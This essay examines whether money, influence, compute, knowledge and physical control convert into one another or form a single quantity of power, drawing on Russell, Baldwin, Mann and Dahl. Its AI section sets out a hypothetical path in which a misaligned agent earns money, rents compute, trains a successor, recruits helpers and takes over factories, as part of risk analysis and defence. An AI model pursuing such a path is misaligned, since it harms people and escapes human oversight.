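# Convertibility among money, influence, compute, knowledge and physical control

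## The five resources and why their convertibility matters

Convertibility among resources is the degree to which the holder of one resource can use it to obtain another. A landowner who sells a field to pay for an election campaign is trying to turn land into money and money into office. A scientist who founds a company is trying to turn knowledge into money. Social theorists have long argued over whether wealth, office, reputation and force are forms of the same thing, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell compared the forms of power to the forms of energy. The question has more recently come up in writing about artificial intelligence (AI), where a common argument holds that an AI system with almost any goal would have reason to seek power. Power in this argument includes money, computers, social influence and factories. The argument's predictions depend a good deal on whether these amount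 to a single resource or several separate ones.

A resource is something that an agent holds and can use to get results. Five kinds matter most here.

| Resource | What it is | Holding it | Using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Cash, deposits and other claims that sellers accept as payment | A firm has $10 million in the bank | The firm pays a builder to put up a warehouse |
| Influence | A standing with other people that makes them likelier to do what its holder asks | A doctor has the trust of a small town | She persuades parents to vaccinate their children |
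| Compute | The computing work that chips can do, counted in operations or in chip-hours | A laboratory has a year's lease on 1,000 AI chips | The laboratory trains a language model on them |
| Knowledge | Information and know-how, in heads, documents or software | A dye maker has a secret process | The dye maker undercuts its rivals |
| Physical control | Possession of a place or machine, firm enough to run it and keep others out | A crew occupies a power station | The crew cuts the current to a district |

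Political scientists often use "influence" as a synonym for power. David Baldwin, for example, uses "influence", "power" and "control" interchangeably in *Power and Social Exchange* (1978). In the table, influence has a narrower meaning. It is a stock, so the doctor has the town's trust even on a day when she asks nothing of anyone. Knowledge includes the capability of an AI system, which is stored in the trained model's weights, the numbers that fix its behaviour. The model's owner can copy the weights like any other file.

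### Holding a resource and having power

Power is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. People easily confuse it with the resources behind it, as when they call an army "a power". Baldwin (1971), in *Money and Power*, objects to this because he sees power as a relation, which is different from the resources it rests on. He starts from the political scientist Robert Dahl's description of power as a relation in which some people's behaviour depends, in some circumstances, on the behaviour of others. In the simplest version, A gets B to do something that B would not otherwise do. On that account, nobody owns power the way they own a coin. Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, could have no purchasing power until Friday arrived, whatever he owned.

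Baldwin defines money as a resource that will very probably, but not certainly, let its holder buy things. A buyer who cannot see, hear or speak may struggle to buy anything, however much cash he carries. Another buyer with no cash may still get the goods because the seller knows him, he has an honest face, or he has something to barter. So money is neither necessary nor sufficient even for purchasing power, which it might seem to guarantee.

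A description of someone's power therefore has to specify its scope (over what), its domain (over whom) and its weight (how much). Baldwin takes these terms from Harold Lasswell and Abraham Kaplan's *Power and Society* (1950) and applies them to money. A dollar has more weight than a dime. Money's scope is limited because it can't ordinarily buy atomic bombs, nerve gas or certain kinds of friendship. Its domain is limited too, since an American quarter buys nothing from a French vending machine. Other resources have similar limits. The doctor's word carries great weight on vaccines but little on car repairs, and her influence doesn't reach people two towns away, who have never heard of her.

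Dahl's relation requires at least two people, which makes it too narrow for the AI argument. Baldwin himself mentions a man who gets apples by picking them from a tree rather than buying them. A machine that runs a mine unaided would get its ore in much the same way. "The ability to bring about outcomes" covers these cases as well as the social ones, and still distinguishes a resource from what its holder can do with it.

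### Four ways to get a loaf of bread

Baldwin's 1978 article gives an example of how different resources can lead to the same result. A customer who wants a shopkeeper to sell him a loaf of bread can pull out a gun, beg on his knees, offer a million dollars, or pay the marked price. Each approach has some chance of success and some drawbacks, and Baldwin expects that paying the marked price will usually strike the best balance.

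The gun uses physical force, and begging relies on whatever goodwill the shopkeeper has for the customer. The other two approaches both use money, but one pays a million dollars for a loaf and the other perhaps three. So a conversion rate, the amount of one resource gained per unit of another, applies only to a particular time, place and scale. It also depends partly on what the parties know, since a customer who had no idea what bread costs might well overpay. Baldwin credits the price system with making it easier to learn the other side's bargaining position.

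Paying a shopkeeper or threatening him with a gun can get someone the same goods, but the two means are not interchangeable. The robber can also empty the till, which no reasonable payment would achieve, but he can't safely return to that shop as a paying customer can.

The sociologist Peter Blau did not count an ordinary purchase as an exercise of power. He reserved the word for cases like the gangster who takes a diamond ring at gunpoint, and did not apply it to the customer who pays a jeweller for one. Baldwin replies that Dahl's broad concept of power includes exchange and still allows rewards to be distinguished from threats. He also doubts that the border between the two is as sharp as Blau's example suggests. A physician who tells a patient that he will die within a year without an expensive operation is also presenting a choice between money and life. The broad usage seems better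 for studying conversion, because Blau's would exclude purchases before anyone had examined what they can accomplish.

As most people understand power, it doesn't always involve an exchange. Physical control, for example, often lets A change what B does without offering or threatening anything, and without B knowing. If A secretly controls the temperature of B's room, A can get B to take off a sweater by turning up the heat.

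### Exchange, production and use without loss

Conversion means using one resource to obtain another, whether or not this consumes the first. That definition takes in processes with quite different bookkeeping.

When a company buys chips, it exchanges money for hardware, and the total amount of each in the world stays the same. The exchange requires a willing seller, and the price of the chips sets the rate.

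Training a model on those chips is production. It uses up chip-hours, which nobody else receives, and creates a new model. No seller has to agree to this. The company also needs data, electricity and skilled engineers, so the return on an extra chip-hour depends on what else it has. The company can resell its chips at some price, but it cannot turn a trained model back into the computing work that went into it. It can only sell the model or the model's services and buy more chip-hours with the proceeds.

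Using a reputation to gain access is different again, because the reputation isn't used up. A respected engineer who uses her name to get a meeting with a minister still has the name afterwards, possibly a better one, so it is hard to say what "influence per meeting" would measure. She does take a risk, because a bad enough meeting could ruin her reputation. The gun in the bread shop is a similar case, since the robber leaves with both the bread and the gun but risks prison.

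Actual cases mix these processes. A company that hires a famous researcher pays her for work, uses the work to produce new methods, and gains some of her standing with investors. Calling all of this "conversion" risks making the other processes seem as easy as a purchase. The fact that money can buy chips within an hour is not evidence that chips yield knowledge at a steady rate or that money can buy trust.

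### Instrumental convergence and its lists of resources

The AI argument starts from instrumental convergence, the claim that some subgoals help with most final goals. If it holds, one can predict some of what an agent will pursue without knowing its final goals. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro wrote that advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives" unless someone explicitly counteracts them. These include acquiring resources and using them efficiently. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk on the paper, lists physical resources, "space, time, free energy and matter", but not money or influence.

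*Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a later Self-Aware Systems text from his website, argues that AI systems will have a motive to take resources others hold "by trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". It also predicts that they will seek information by trading, spying, breaking in or building better sensors. As in the bread shop example, but on a larger scale, several routes lead to the same result, and their downsides differ greatly.

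The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the claim its best-known wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He calls certain instrumental values convergent because attaining them would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom discusses cognitive enhancement, technology and resource acquisition separately, but he makes a strong statement about conversion in the passage on resources. He writes that an agent with mature technology could use time, space, matter and free energy to serve almost any goal, whether as computers, backup systems or defences.

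The condition about technology matters because, according to Bostrom, agents that can't convert generic physical resources into useful infrastructure may often find it not worth acquiring more of them. He says the same may hold for agents with rivals of similar power. He also mentions that people accumulate wealth to gain status, friends and influence, but this describes their motives, and he doesn't say how often they succeed.

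The fully mixed list comes from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which names money, material goods, compute, infrastructure, energy, skilled labour and social influence. Carlsmith argues that if control over such things would help an AI system reach its objectives, a sufficiently sophisticated planner should be expected to act on that. He adds that they are useful for a very wide variety of objectives. By "power" he means roughly the type of thing that helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives in a given environment. Under this definition, money in a working market is itself power, whereas for Baldwin it is a base for power.

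Researchers were fairly late to group all of these under the word "power". Tarsney notes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) that power plays little explicit role in Omohundro's and Bostrom's original papers. Later researchers made it a convergent goal in its own right. Tarsney thinks resources, information and cognitive enhancement all clearly increase an agent's power to achieve its goals, but other philosophers, including Dmitri Gallow and David Thorstad, doubt that anyone has shown power to be a convergent goal. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also uses the word in this broad sense, describing power seeking as preserving options and acquiring resources whatever the goal. Its example is a supply-chain system that would favour backup suppliers, dedicated computers and its own uninterrupted operation.

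The argument seems to depend on some conversion between resources, although none of these writers claims outright that the items on the list are a single quantity. Carlsmith considers systems that outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that confer power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion, but not necessarily at everything. His conclusion concerns the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity. A system that begins with an advantage in one or two resources can bring that about only if it can use them to obtain others, or if one resource is enough by itself. Convertibility also matters for defence. Guarding power stations and weapons achieves little if an AI system remains free to earn money and can easily convert it into other resources, but guarding a point where conversion is difficult or impossible is very valuable.

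### A path from money to physical control

Suppose that an AI agent, a system that plans and acts over many steps with little supervision, has an internet connection and a goal that its makers did not intend. The example below shows how it could convert one resource into another. The conditions in the example come largely from Carlsmith's discussion of how such a system might gain power.

1. Knowledge into money. The agent sells programming work to clients online, which is an exchange. It could also invest or steal. How much it gets depends on its starting position, its abilities and the competition.
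2. Money into compute. It rents chips from a cloud company, another exchange. Chips may be plentiful in an AI-driven economy and still be in high demand.
3. Compute into knowledge. It runs more copies of itself and trains a more capable successor. This is production, and it may require data and real-world trial and error as well as chips.
4. Money and knowledge into influence. It pays some people to act for it and wins over others by promises or persuasion. The payments are an exchange. Loyalty that outlasts the payments would be something else.
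5. Influence into physical control. Through its human helpers it comes to run a data centre, a laboratory and a factory. Carlsmith expects automated sites to be easier for an AI system to control than sites that need human labour.

Each step is a conversion that has to be tested separately, because success at one is little evidence of success at the next. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, apply the same standard to catastrophe scenarios in general. They require an empirical or theoretical argument for each transition, since evidence for one step does not automatically support the whole pathway. The order of the steps can also vary. An agent good enough at hacking might go straight from knowledge to control of an automated factory without earning any money.

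The test also has to account for scale. An agent that makes $500 a month from small programming jobs has completed the first conversion, but $500 is far too little to buy a factory. A conversion rate that holds for small amounts may not hold for large ones, because large conversions attract attention. Carlsmith points out that research and manufacturing can require large, noticeable infrastructure, and that seeking power becomes harder once people have detected it and are trying to stop it. The agent's later conversions may therefore be harder than its earlier ones simply because someone has started watching.

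## What it would take for them to be one quantity

In *Power*, Russell (1938) sets out to prove that power is the fundamental concept in social science in the same sense that energy is in physics. He counts wealth, armaments, civil authority and influence on opinion among its forms, and holds that none of them is the source of the others. Wealth can come from military power or from influence over opinion, and either of those can come from wealth. He describes power as "continually passing from any one of its forms into any other", and thinks social scientists should look for the laws of these transformations.

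Russell was arguing against military historians who had treated armies in isolation, and against many of his contemporaries, who treated economic power or propaganda as the origin of all other power. He grants that a nearly unanimous opinion can be irresistible, but people with armies or money can use them to produce propaganda. That these forms of power can produce one another is a good reason to study them together, but it doesn't show that they are one quantity, because one thing can produce another without the two being the same. For example, rain grows the grass that feeds cattle, but we don't measure rain and cattle in a common unit.

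For the analogy with energy to be exact, power would need a conserved total, fixed conversion rates and a common unit. The total energy of a closed system stays constant, so energy that disappears in one form must appear in another. The conversion rates are fixed, so about 4.2 joules of mechanical work always warms a gram of water by one degree Celsius. The joule is defined by the work a force does when it moves an object over a distance, so physicists can measure energy without having to say what it is in itself. Power has no known counterpart to the joule. "The ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes" is a usable definition, but it gives no rule for how many outcomes of one sort equal an outcome of another.

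Conservation fails for at least one of the five resources. When a company copies a trained model's weights to a second server, it has two copies and has used up only a little storage and electricity. When the only copy of a secret recipe burns, the knowledge vanishes and nothing else increases. A defender of the analogy might answer that relative advantage is what stays constant, since a recipe that everybody has gives nobody an edge. There is something in this. But if power means a share of some total, the shares add up to one by arithmetic, whatever happens in the world, and that tells us nothing about the rate at which money becomes influence. (The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu nevertheless proposed a conservation principle for the forms of capital.)

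Even energy doesn't convert freely between all its forms. Work turns into heat completely, but heat turns back into work only in part. *The Physics and Mathematics of the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (Lieb and Yngvason, 1999) paraphrases Lord Kelvin's version of the law, which rules out any process whose sole result is that a body cools and work gets done. A tank of water warmed by stirring contains all the energy that went into it, but it is much less useful than the raised weight that drove the paddle. So a count of joules doesn't measure what someone can do with them. Entropy comes closer, so it is the better model for a measure of power.

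### The charge against economics

Economists have borrowed the mathematics of energy before. The historian of economics Philip Mirowski, in *More Heat Than Light* (1989), called neoclassical economics a "brazen daylight robbery" of nineteenth-century physics. *More Light and Less Heat* (Hands, 1992) summarises his charge that the economists of the 1870s substituted utility, the satisfaction that people get from goods, for energy. The physics depends on conditions that the economics could not meet. In a swinging pendulum, potential and kinetic energy add up to a constant. The economic equivalent would be that utility and income add up to a constant, although they have different units.

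Potential energy is also path-independent, so a climber has the same potential energy at the summit whichever route she took. If utility worked this way, the order in which someone consumes goods would make no difference to it. The mathematics is also reversible in time, which would imply that consuming something never changes a person's tastes.

Hands accepts most of the history but doubts that the damage is so great. He argues that economists never imposed the full set of conditions. The usual one, which Paul Samuelson formulated in 1950, is enough to recover a utility function from people's purchases, but it is weaker than the condition that would make prices behave like forces in a physical field. Hands considers the stronger condition empirically false. *A Comment on Philip Mirowski's Analysis of Utility Theory* (2009) also criticizes *More Heat Than Light*, arguing that although the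 early neoclassical economists, except Carl Menger, mentioned the analogy themselves, Mirowski went beyond their statements when he described their model as purely a transposition of physics.

Hands's objections seem fair, but they don't refute the warning about conditions. Anyone who uses equations made for energy to describe the five resources also assumes path independence and conservation, and has to check that both hold. Checking path independence requires only the conversion rates.

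### The loop test

Let r(i,j) be the number of units of resource j that an agent gets for one unit of resource i. A set of prices p fits the rates exactly if r(i,j) = p(i)/p(j) for every conversion. For example, one unit of a resource priced at 6 should convert into three units of a resource priced at 2.

*An Arbitrage Interpretation of Classical Optimization* (Ellerman, 1990) states that exact prices of this kind exist if and only if the conversion rates multiply to 1 around every loop, meaning every chain of conversions that leads back to the resource it started with. The same condition guarantees path independence, so an agent who converts i into j ends up with the same amount by every route. If a loop of currency trades returned more than 1, a trader could profit just by going round it, which is called arbitrage. Ellerman traces the result to the economist Augustin Cournot, who published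 it in 1838, and to Gustav Kirchhoff's 1847 law that the voltages around any closed circuit sum to zero.

Suppose one unit of money rents four units of compute, one unit of compute produces half a unit of knowledge, and one unit of knowledge sells for half a unit of money. Converting one unit of money into compute, then knowledge, then back into money returns 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1 unit. If money has a price of 1, compute must have a price of 0.25 and knowledge a price of 0.5. A bundle of ten units of money, eight of compute and six of knowledge is then worth 10 + 2 + 3 = 15. Setting the price of money at 1 is arbitrary, like choosing between pounds and pence, but the ratios between prices are not. There must also be a route from every resource to every other. If nothing converts into or out of territory, its price is undetermined, even if the rates around every loop among the other resources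 multiply to 1.

Ellerman's theorem assumes that every conversion can also run backwards at the reciprocal rate. That is a reasonable idealisation for currencies exchanged without fees, but not for production, such as training a model. Where conversions are lossy or run only one way, an inequality must replace the exact equation. Positive prices are then acceptable as long as no conversion creates value, meaning r(i,j) × p(j) never exceeds p(i).

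Suppose that knowledge sells for only 0.3 units of money. The exchange rates around the loop now multiply to 0.6, so an agent who goes round it loses 40% of what it started with. With money still at 1, compute can be priced anywhere from 0.15 to 0.25, and knowledge from 0.3 to 0.5. Many sets of prices fit, and they give different values for some bundles.

If knowledge sells for 0.6 instead, the rates around the loop multiply to 1.2. An agent with 100 units of money has 120 after one circuit and 144 after two. No set of positive prices fits these rates. Ellerman notes that if the rates stayed fixed, agents could generate any quantity of any commodity, so everything would be free. In practice the gains usually shrink, because customers run out or the rent on chips goes up. The loop may also use inputs that the calculation leaves out. A farmer harvests more corn than she sows because sunlight,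 water and her labour go into the crop. Rates that multiply to more than 1 are therefore a sign of production, and the quantity that grows around the loop is not conserved.

### Money and influence at half rates

The lossy case is the most relevant to the five resources. Suppose, for example, that one unit of money can be converted into 0.5 units of influence, and one unit of influence into 0.5 units of money. Converting money to influence and back then returns 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the original amount, a loss of 75%.

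Let money have a price of 1 and influence a price of q. Converting either into the other must not create value. One unit of money converts into 0.5 units of influence, so 0.5 × q can be at most 1 and q can be at most 2. One unit of influence converts into 0.5 units of money, so q must be at least 0.5. Every price from 0.5 to 2 is equally consistent with these rates. The table compares ten units of money with different amounts of influence.

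| Amount of influence | Its value in money | Compared with ten units of money |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 to 8 | The money ranks higher |
| 8 | 4 to 16 | Neither ranks higher |
| 30 | 15 to 60 | The influence ranks higher |

The conversions themselves give the same results. The agent with ten units of money can obtain only five of influence, and the agent with eight units of influence can obtain only four of money, so neither can get what the other has. An agent with thirty units of influence can obtain fifteen of money, which is more than the first agent's ten. At these rates, ten units of money are unranked against any amount of influence between five and twenty.

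Some mixed bundles are still comparable. Ten units of money with four of influence rank above six of each, because the agent can spend four units of money to gain two of influence and end up with six of each. An agent that starts with six of each can't reach ten and four, because giving up two units of influence raises its money only to seven.

The unranked zone shrinks as conversion losses fall. If both rates were 0.9 instead of 0.5, the price of influence would have to lie between 0.9 and about 1.11, and ten units of money would be unranked only against amounts of influence between 9 and about 11.1. An analyst could then treat the two as one quantity and seldom go wrong. If neither resource converted into the other at all, any positive price would fit. Whether two resources are one quantity is therefore partly a matter of degree, and the round-trip loss is a good guide to it.

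All of this assumes that rates don't change with the size of the conversion. Where they do, a ranking of small bundles may not hold for large ones.

### When a single measure exists

Physicists and mathematicians study such questions in resource theories. *A mathematical theory of resources* (Coecke, Fritz and Spekkens, 2014) gives a general form that covers chemistry, communication over noisy channels and quantum entanglement, a link between particles that physicists use to process information. In many of these theories, the theorist first decides which operations are free, then works out which resources those operations can convert into which others. The result is a ranking, though some pairs of resources may have no order because neither can be converted into the other. A measure assigns a number to each resource so that no free operation raises the number.

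Coecke and colleagues consider the ranking more fundamental than any measure of it, and call a measure "a rather crude way of expressing facts" about the ranking. If the ranking leaves some pairs unranked, two measures can both respect every conversion and still disagree about those pairs. In the money and influence example, an analyst who values each unit of influence at 0.6 units of money puts eight units at 4.8, and one who values each at 1.9 puts them at 15.2. Neither is mistaken, but only the second ranks eight units of influence above ten of money.

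*Resource convertibility and ordered commutative monoids* (Tobias Fritz, 2015) works out when one measure is enough. It assumes there is a resource, like money, that can buy every other resource and also pay for getting rid of it. Each resource then has a single price if the rate for converting it into money, multiplied by the rate for converting money back into it, equals 1. Otherwise its buying price is higher than its selling price.

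Fritz makes the condition fairly easy to meet. Agents may convert in bulk, add a small amount of something else to start a conversion, and borrow catalysts, which a conversion requires but doesn't use up. The reputation that got the engineer her meeting with the minister was a catalyst. Even so, Fritz expects theories with perfect conversion in both directions to be "still quite rare".

He also separates measures from conservation laws, which Russell's analogy treats as the same thing. Under a conservation law, some quantity stays the same through every conversion, even an irreversible one. Chemistry has one such law for each element, because a reaction never changes the number of hydrogen atoms or zinc atoms. But a chemist can't tell from these counts alone which reactions will happen. A field can therefore have many conserved quantities without a single measure of what converts into what.

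Entropy is the opposite case, a single measure that is not conserved. Lieb and Yngvason construct it from a ranking of the states of physical systems. One state ranks before another if a process can lead from the first to the second and its only effect on the surroundings is an exchange of energy with a mechanical source, such as a weight that rises or falls. They call such a process adiabatic, even if it is violent. They prove that, for every system, each state can be assigned one number, its entropy, such that an adiabatic process can lead from state X to state Y exactly when the entropy of Y is at least as high as that of X.

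The proof depends on what Lieb and Yngvason call the comparison hypothesis, which is that for any two states in a given class, an adiabatic process can lead from at least one to the other. They point out that this is not true of all states, since nobody can transmute lead into gold this way, and they restrict the hypothesis to classes where it holds. *Foundations of entropy in complex systems* (2026) likewise treats it as a requirement beyond the axioms that yield the ranking. Lieb and Yngvason say that most earlier writers took the hypothesis for granted, and they derive it from assumptions about pressure and thermal equilibrium.

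No known social mechanism keeps the conversion rates among the five resources consistent. Markets come closest, because traders who notice a profitable loop of exchanges will use it until the rates adjust and the profit disappears. But traders can only do this with things that people buy and sell.

Being able to compare every pair of bundles may still not be enough to set a price. Fritz gives the example of a ranking that works like alphabetical order. Suppose any amount of territory outranks any sum of money, and money only breaks ties. Every pair of bundles then has a ranking, but no price of land can express it, because a large enough sum of money will exceed any price put on an acre.

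### Three theses

People who say that money, influence, compute, knowledge and physical control are all power can be making claims of very different strength. The strongest claim is that the five are forms of a single thing that stays constant in total and changes form at fixed rates, as energy does. The copying of knowledge refutes this claim, unless someone can identify a hidden quantity that falls by the right amount whenever a file is copied.

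The thesis of one measure is the weaker claim that a single number ranks every bundle of resources by the power it gives, whether or not anything is conserved. If conversion is the only evidence, establishing this requires that each resource can be converted into every other and back with little or no loss. Two currencies in a busy market come close to meeting this requirement. Whether money and trust do, or compute and territory, has to be tested separately for each pair.

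The weakest thesis is that power partially orders bundles of the five resources, meaning that some bundles clearly give more power than others but many pairs cannot be ranked. This is hard to deny, because an agent with more of all five resources than its rival can normally do everything the rival can and more. Tarsney has formally proved that comparisons of power are incomplete in this way.

Russell himself holds something close to this weakest thesis. He defines power as "the production of intended effects" and infers that it is a quantitative concept. But he then imagines two artists who both want to paint good pictures and become rich. One achieves only the first aim, and the other only the second. Russell concludes that there is no way to estimate which has more power, although he thinks it is easy to say, roughly, that someone who achieves many intended effects has more power than someone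 who achieves only a few.

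## One basic form of power or several sources

Russell denied that any one form of power is the source of the rest. Many writers have disagreed with him. Some have argued that all power rests on production, others on force, and others on opinion.

### Production, force and opinion

Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels considered economic power basic. They held that the way a society produces its food, tools and other goods shapes its laws, government and ideas. In *Anti-Dühring* (1877), Engels defended this view against the philosopher Eugen Dühring, who considered force more basic. Dühring's example was Robinson Crusoe, who enslaved Friday "sword in hand". Dühring saw economic dependence as only a softened, indirect form of such acts. Engels replied that force depends on whoever can produce weapons. Somebody had to make Crusoe's sword, and if Friday got hold of a loaded revolver, he could make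 Crusoe work for him.

Engels quotes a matching argument from Dühring, who claimed that nobody had ever farmed large estates without first subjecting other people to slavery or forced labour, so a great landowner's wealth presupposes power over people. Engels shows that power over people depends on wealth, and Dühring shows the reverse, but neither shows that the form of power he favours depends on nothing else.

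Being necessary also doesn't put someone in charge. A king can't fight without a swordsmith, but the swordsmith doesn't rule the kingdom. In *The Four Networks Theory of Power*, the American sociologist G. William Domhoff draws on the work of another sociologist, Michael Mann, to describe Chinese history in similar terms. He writes that farm surpluses and trade made the successive Chinese states possible, but that those states always kept the economy under their control. Chinese traders, in his account, never had anything like the centuries of relative independence that traders had in medieval Europe. This is a very broad summary of a long history, but if it is even roughly right, control of production does not always bring control of the state.

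The best argument for force is that it is the last resort, and this argument doesn't depend on Dühring's history. A creditor can sue a debtor, and a court can order payment, but if the debtor still refuses, someone has to take the goods. The political scientist Robert Gilpin called force "the ultimate form of power", and the intelligence official Ray Cline described war as the "true end game" of international politics. Baldwin quotes both in *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979) and disagrees. He thinks "ultimate" makes sense only if all forms of power lie on a single scale of effectiveness. In his view, force works very well in some situations and backfires in others, and most states settle most of their disputes without using or threatening it.

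The United States, for example, had an enormous advantage in weapons in Vietnam but failed to achieve its goals. Some scholars replied that it had the power but lacked the will to use it. Guzzini (2010), in *Power analysis*, objects that this reply can explain away any result. Baldwin's other cases are less clear. He doubts that American threats of force worked better than the Arab oil embargo in 1973. He also suspects that the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 caused lasting resentment, but says he doesn't want to push this argument too far. His caution seems wise, since communist rule there lasted another two decades.

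The philosopher David Hume gave the classic argument that power rests on opinion in *Of the First Principles of Government*. He was struck by how easily a few people govern a great many. He reasoned that the governed always have the greater force, so their governors have "nothing to support them but opinion". He applied this even to despots. A sultan may drive his unarmed subjects like cattle, but he needs guards to do it, and he has to lead them by what they believe.

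Kingston University's *David Hume*, a summary of the essays, describes the opinions Hume had in mind, including the belief that a government has a right to rule (which later writers would call legitimacy) and beliefs about who has a right to property. Hume rejected the claim that property is the foundation of all government, because it leaves out the right to rule. He treated fear, affection and private advantage as secondary. Fear is secondary because a tyrant whom nobody else obeyed could threaten people only with his own physical strength.

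Opinion can also limit what a ruler can do, even one reputed to be absolute. Hume observed that a sultan could take any individual's life or fortune but could not impose a new tax, while a French king could tax at will but would find it dangerous to attack his subjects' lives and fortunes.

Hume's argument assumes that the many can outfight the few. That is plausible where people are about equally strong and equally armed, but for centuries an armoured man on horseback could defeat many peasants. Domhoff reports that feudal lords held down the peasantry with their own military strength, although religion helped to justify this. Then, in a series of battles between 1302 and 1315, infantry with spears in close formation defeated mounted nobles. The nobility increasingly had to turn to the state for a standing army of foot soldiers to protect its lands. Power shifted because a method of fighting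 had changed, without any earlier change in opinion about who had a right to rule.

Hume could answer that the lords needed loyal followers and the infantry needed men willing to stand in line. That supports the weaker claim that opinion is necessary wherever force depends on people, but this claim would not apply to a ruler whose guards were machines.

### Writers who count several sources

The sociologist Max Weber distinguished class, status and party. Class is a person's position in the market, such as owning land or having only labour to sell. Status is the honour a person receives from others. A party, in Weber's broad sense, is any group that organises to influence what a community does. The three often go together, but a person can have one without the others. A newly rich family may be excluded from high society, and an aristocrat may keep his title and social standing after losing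 his fortune. The sociologist John Scott also draws on Weber's distinction between power that works through people's interests, as in a market, and power that works through authority, where people obey a command.

Lasswell and Kaplan went further and listed eight "base values", which are things people want that can also be a basis for power. They are power, rectitude (moral standing), respect, affection, wealth, well-being, enlightenment (knowledge) and skill. Power is itself on the list because someone who has power over one group can use it to gain power over another, as a general does when he sends his troops to arrest a government.

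The list only partly matches the five resources. Wealth is close to money, and enlightenment and skill both fall under knowledge. Respect, affection and rectitude would all count as influence, although they differ, since a village may love its doctor without thinking her especially upright. Nothing on the list corresponds neatly to compute or to physical control of a place.

Lasswell and Kaplan held that "none of the forms of power is basic to all the others". They objected to the "pseudosimplification" of any "unitary conception of power", which treats power as the same thing always and everywhere. They wrote that the forms of power have only an effect on policy in common. What someone can affect, and on what basis, varies between cultures and even between power structures within one culture, so only studying actual practice can establish it. Baldwin agrees and adds that a unitary conception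 does less harm in economics because economists can express the different bases of purchasing power in money.

Mann's *The Sources of Social Power* (1986) begins with organisations. He holds that four networks of organisations have mattered most in history.

| Source | What its organisations do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ideological | Provide meaning, norms and ritual | The Catholic Church |
| Economic | Extract, transform, distribute and consume the products of nature | Merchants and their markets |
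| Military | Organise physical violence | An army or a guerrilla band |
| Political | Regulate a territory and settle disputes in it | A state |

Mann argues that these networks are primary because they give people the means to reach goals of any kind, not because people desire wealth or faith more than other things.

Most theorists treat military power as part of the power of the state. Domhoff gives Mann's historical reasons for separating them:

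- The earliest states had little or no military capability. They coordinated people, often in close alliance with religious institutions.
- Most states in history have not controlled all the armed forces in the territory they claimed to regulate.
- Some armies have gone out and conquered without being under the control of the state they lived in.
- Even an army that officially answers to the state is usually a separate institution, so its officers can overthrow the politicians.

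The last reason matters most for conversion. In a coup, officers use military power to obtain political power, which they would not need to do if the two were the same.

In Mann's account, one or two of the four sources usually dominate in a given period, but which ones dominate changes over time. Domhoff reports that for most of history military power reached farther than economic or political power, even though until recently an army could carry only enough food for a march of 50 to 60 miles. Economic networks have overtaken military power in reach in the last few centuries. As late as 1505, the functions of a European state almost certainly used less than 1% of national wealth. Large guns that could destroy castles then made big armies necessary, and only states with the loyalty of lords and merchants could afford such armies.

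Another reason Domhoff gives for why no source has ultimate primacy is that organisations can turn any source into any other. Religious organisations can raise armies, and armies can seize states. Like Russell, he compares power to energy, but he concludes from this only that power has no primary form. He doesn't say how much military power a given amount of religious power will yield, or whether military power can be turned into religious power equally well.

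### Where power comes from and who ends up with it

Whether sources of power have different origins is a separate question from whether the same people hold them. The same family might get its money from a mill, its council seat from an election and its good name from the local church. Mann's argument is mainly about origins, while the best-known American dispute about power in the 1950s and 1960s was about who held it.

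The sociologist C. Wright Mills argued in *The Power Elite* (1956) that the people at the top of the largest corporations, the federal executive and the armed forces formed an overlapping national elite. He relied mainly on evidence about their positions, backgrounds and careers, including moves between these hierarchies. Domhoff recounts that Dahl thought this was the wrong way to study power. Dahl and other pluralists preferred to trace who influenced particular decisions, an approach they called the "decisional method".

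Dahl applied the method to New Haven, Connecticut, a city of about 160,000 people, in *Who Governs?* (1961). He and his assistants interviewed participants and followed decisions on urban redevelopment, public schools and party nominations. Domhoff summarises the findings in *Who Really Ruled in Dahl's New Haven?* before criticising them. The mayor and his aides started new programmes, then persuaded business, Yale University and the public to support them. Business leaders could often block proposals that hurt them but seldom took the initiative. Dahl called the pattern "dispersed inequalities", meaning that wealth, social standing, knowledge, legitimacy and public office were each unequally distributed, but no single group had all of them.

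Dahl also compared two lists. One had 231 "social notables", families that had attended the local debutante ball in any of three years. The other had 238 "economic notables", such as bank directors, heads of large companies and owners of valuable property. Only 24 people were on both.

Domhoff later restudied New Haven using archives that Dahl had ignored or could not have seen, new interviews, and the transcripts of Dahl's interviews, which Dahl let him use. To identify upper-class families, he used membership of three social clubs instead of the ball, because an earlier study of New Haven had found that clubs were the most accurate guide to a family's class. To identify the business community, he traced which companies with assets of at least $1 million shared directors, and added the main law firms. Of the 319 local directors and law partners in this network, 56% belonged to at least one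 of the clubs. Of the 91 New Haven residents who sat on two or more boards, 80% did. The club families made up about 0.8% of the county's population.

Much of the disagreement about overlap comes from how social notables are defined, since admission to a ball is a stricter test than club membership. But wealth and social standing went together in New Haven under either definition, and Dahl's own figures show more clustering than he acknowledged. About 10% of his economic notables were also social notables, while the 231 families he counted as social notables would have made up well under 1% of the city, even at four people per family.

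It is less clear how one person comes to hold several forms of power. A banker may get into a club because of his bank, or onto a board through friends at the club, and both are conversions. But he may have inherited both places from his father, in which case his position is poor evidence of what an outsider with money could obtain.

For politics, Domhoff relies on documents and testimony. The archival documents he found show a Yale trustee lobbying the federal government for redevelopment money and the Chamber of Commerce fully supporting the programme. In an interview he also found, Harold Grabino of the city's Redevelopment Agency told one of Dahl's assistants that nothing happened in the city without the approval of the First New Haven National Bank. In one project, the city generally planned to lease land, but the bank wanted to own its site and was going to get it.

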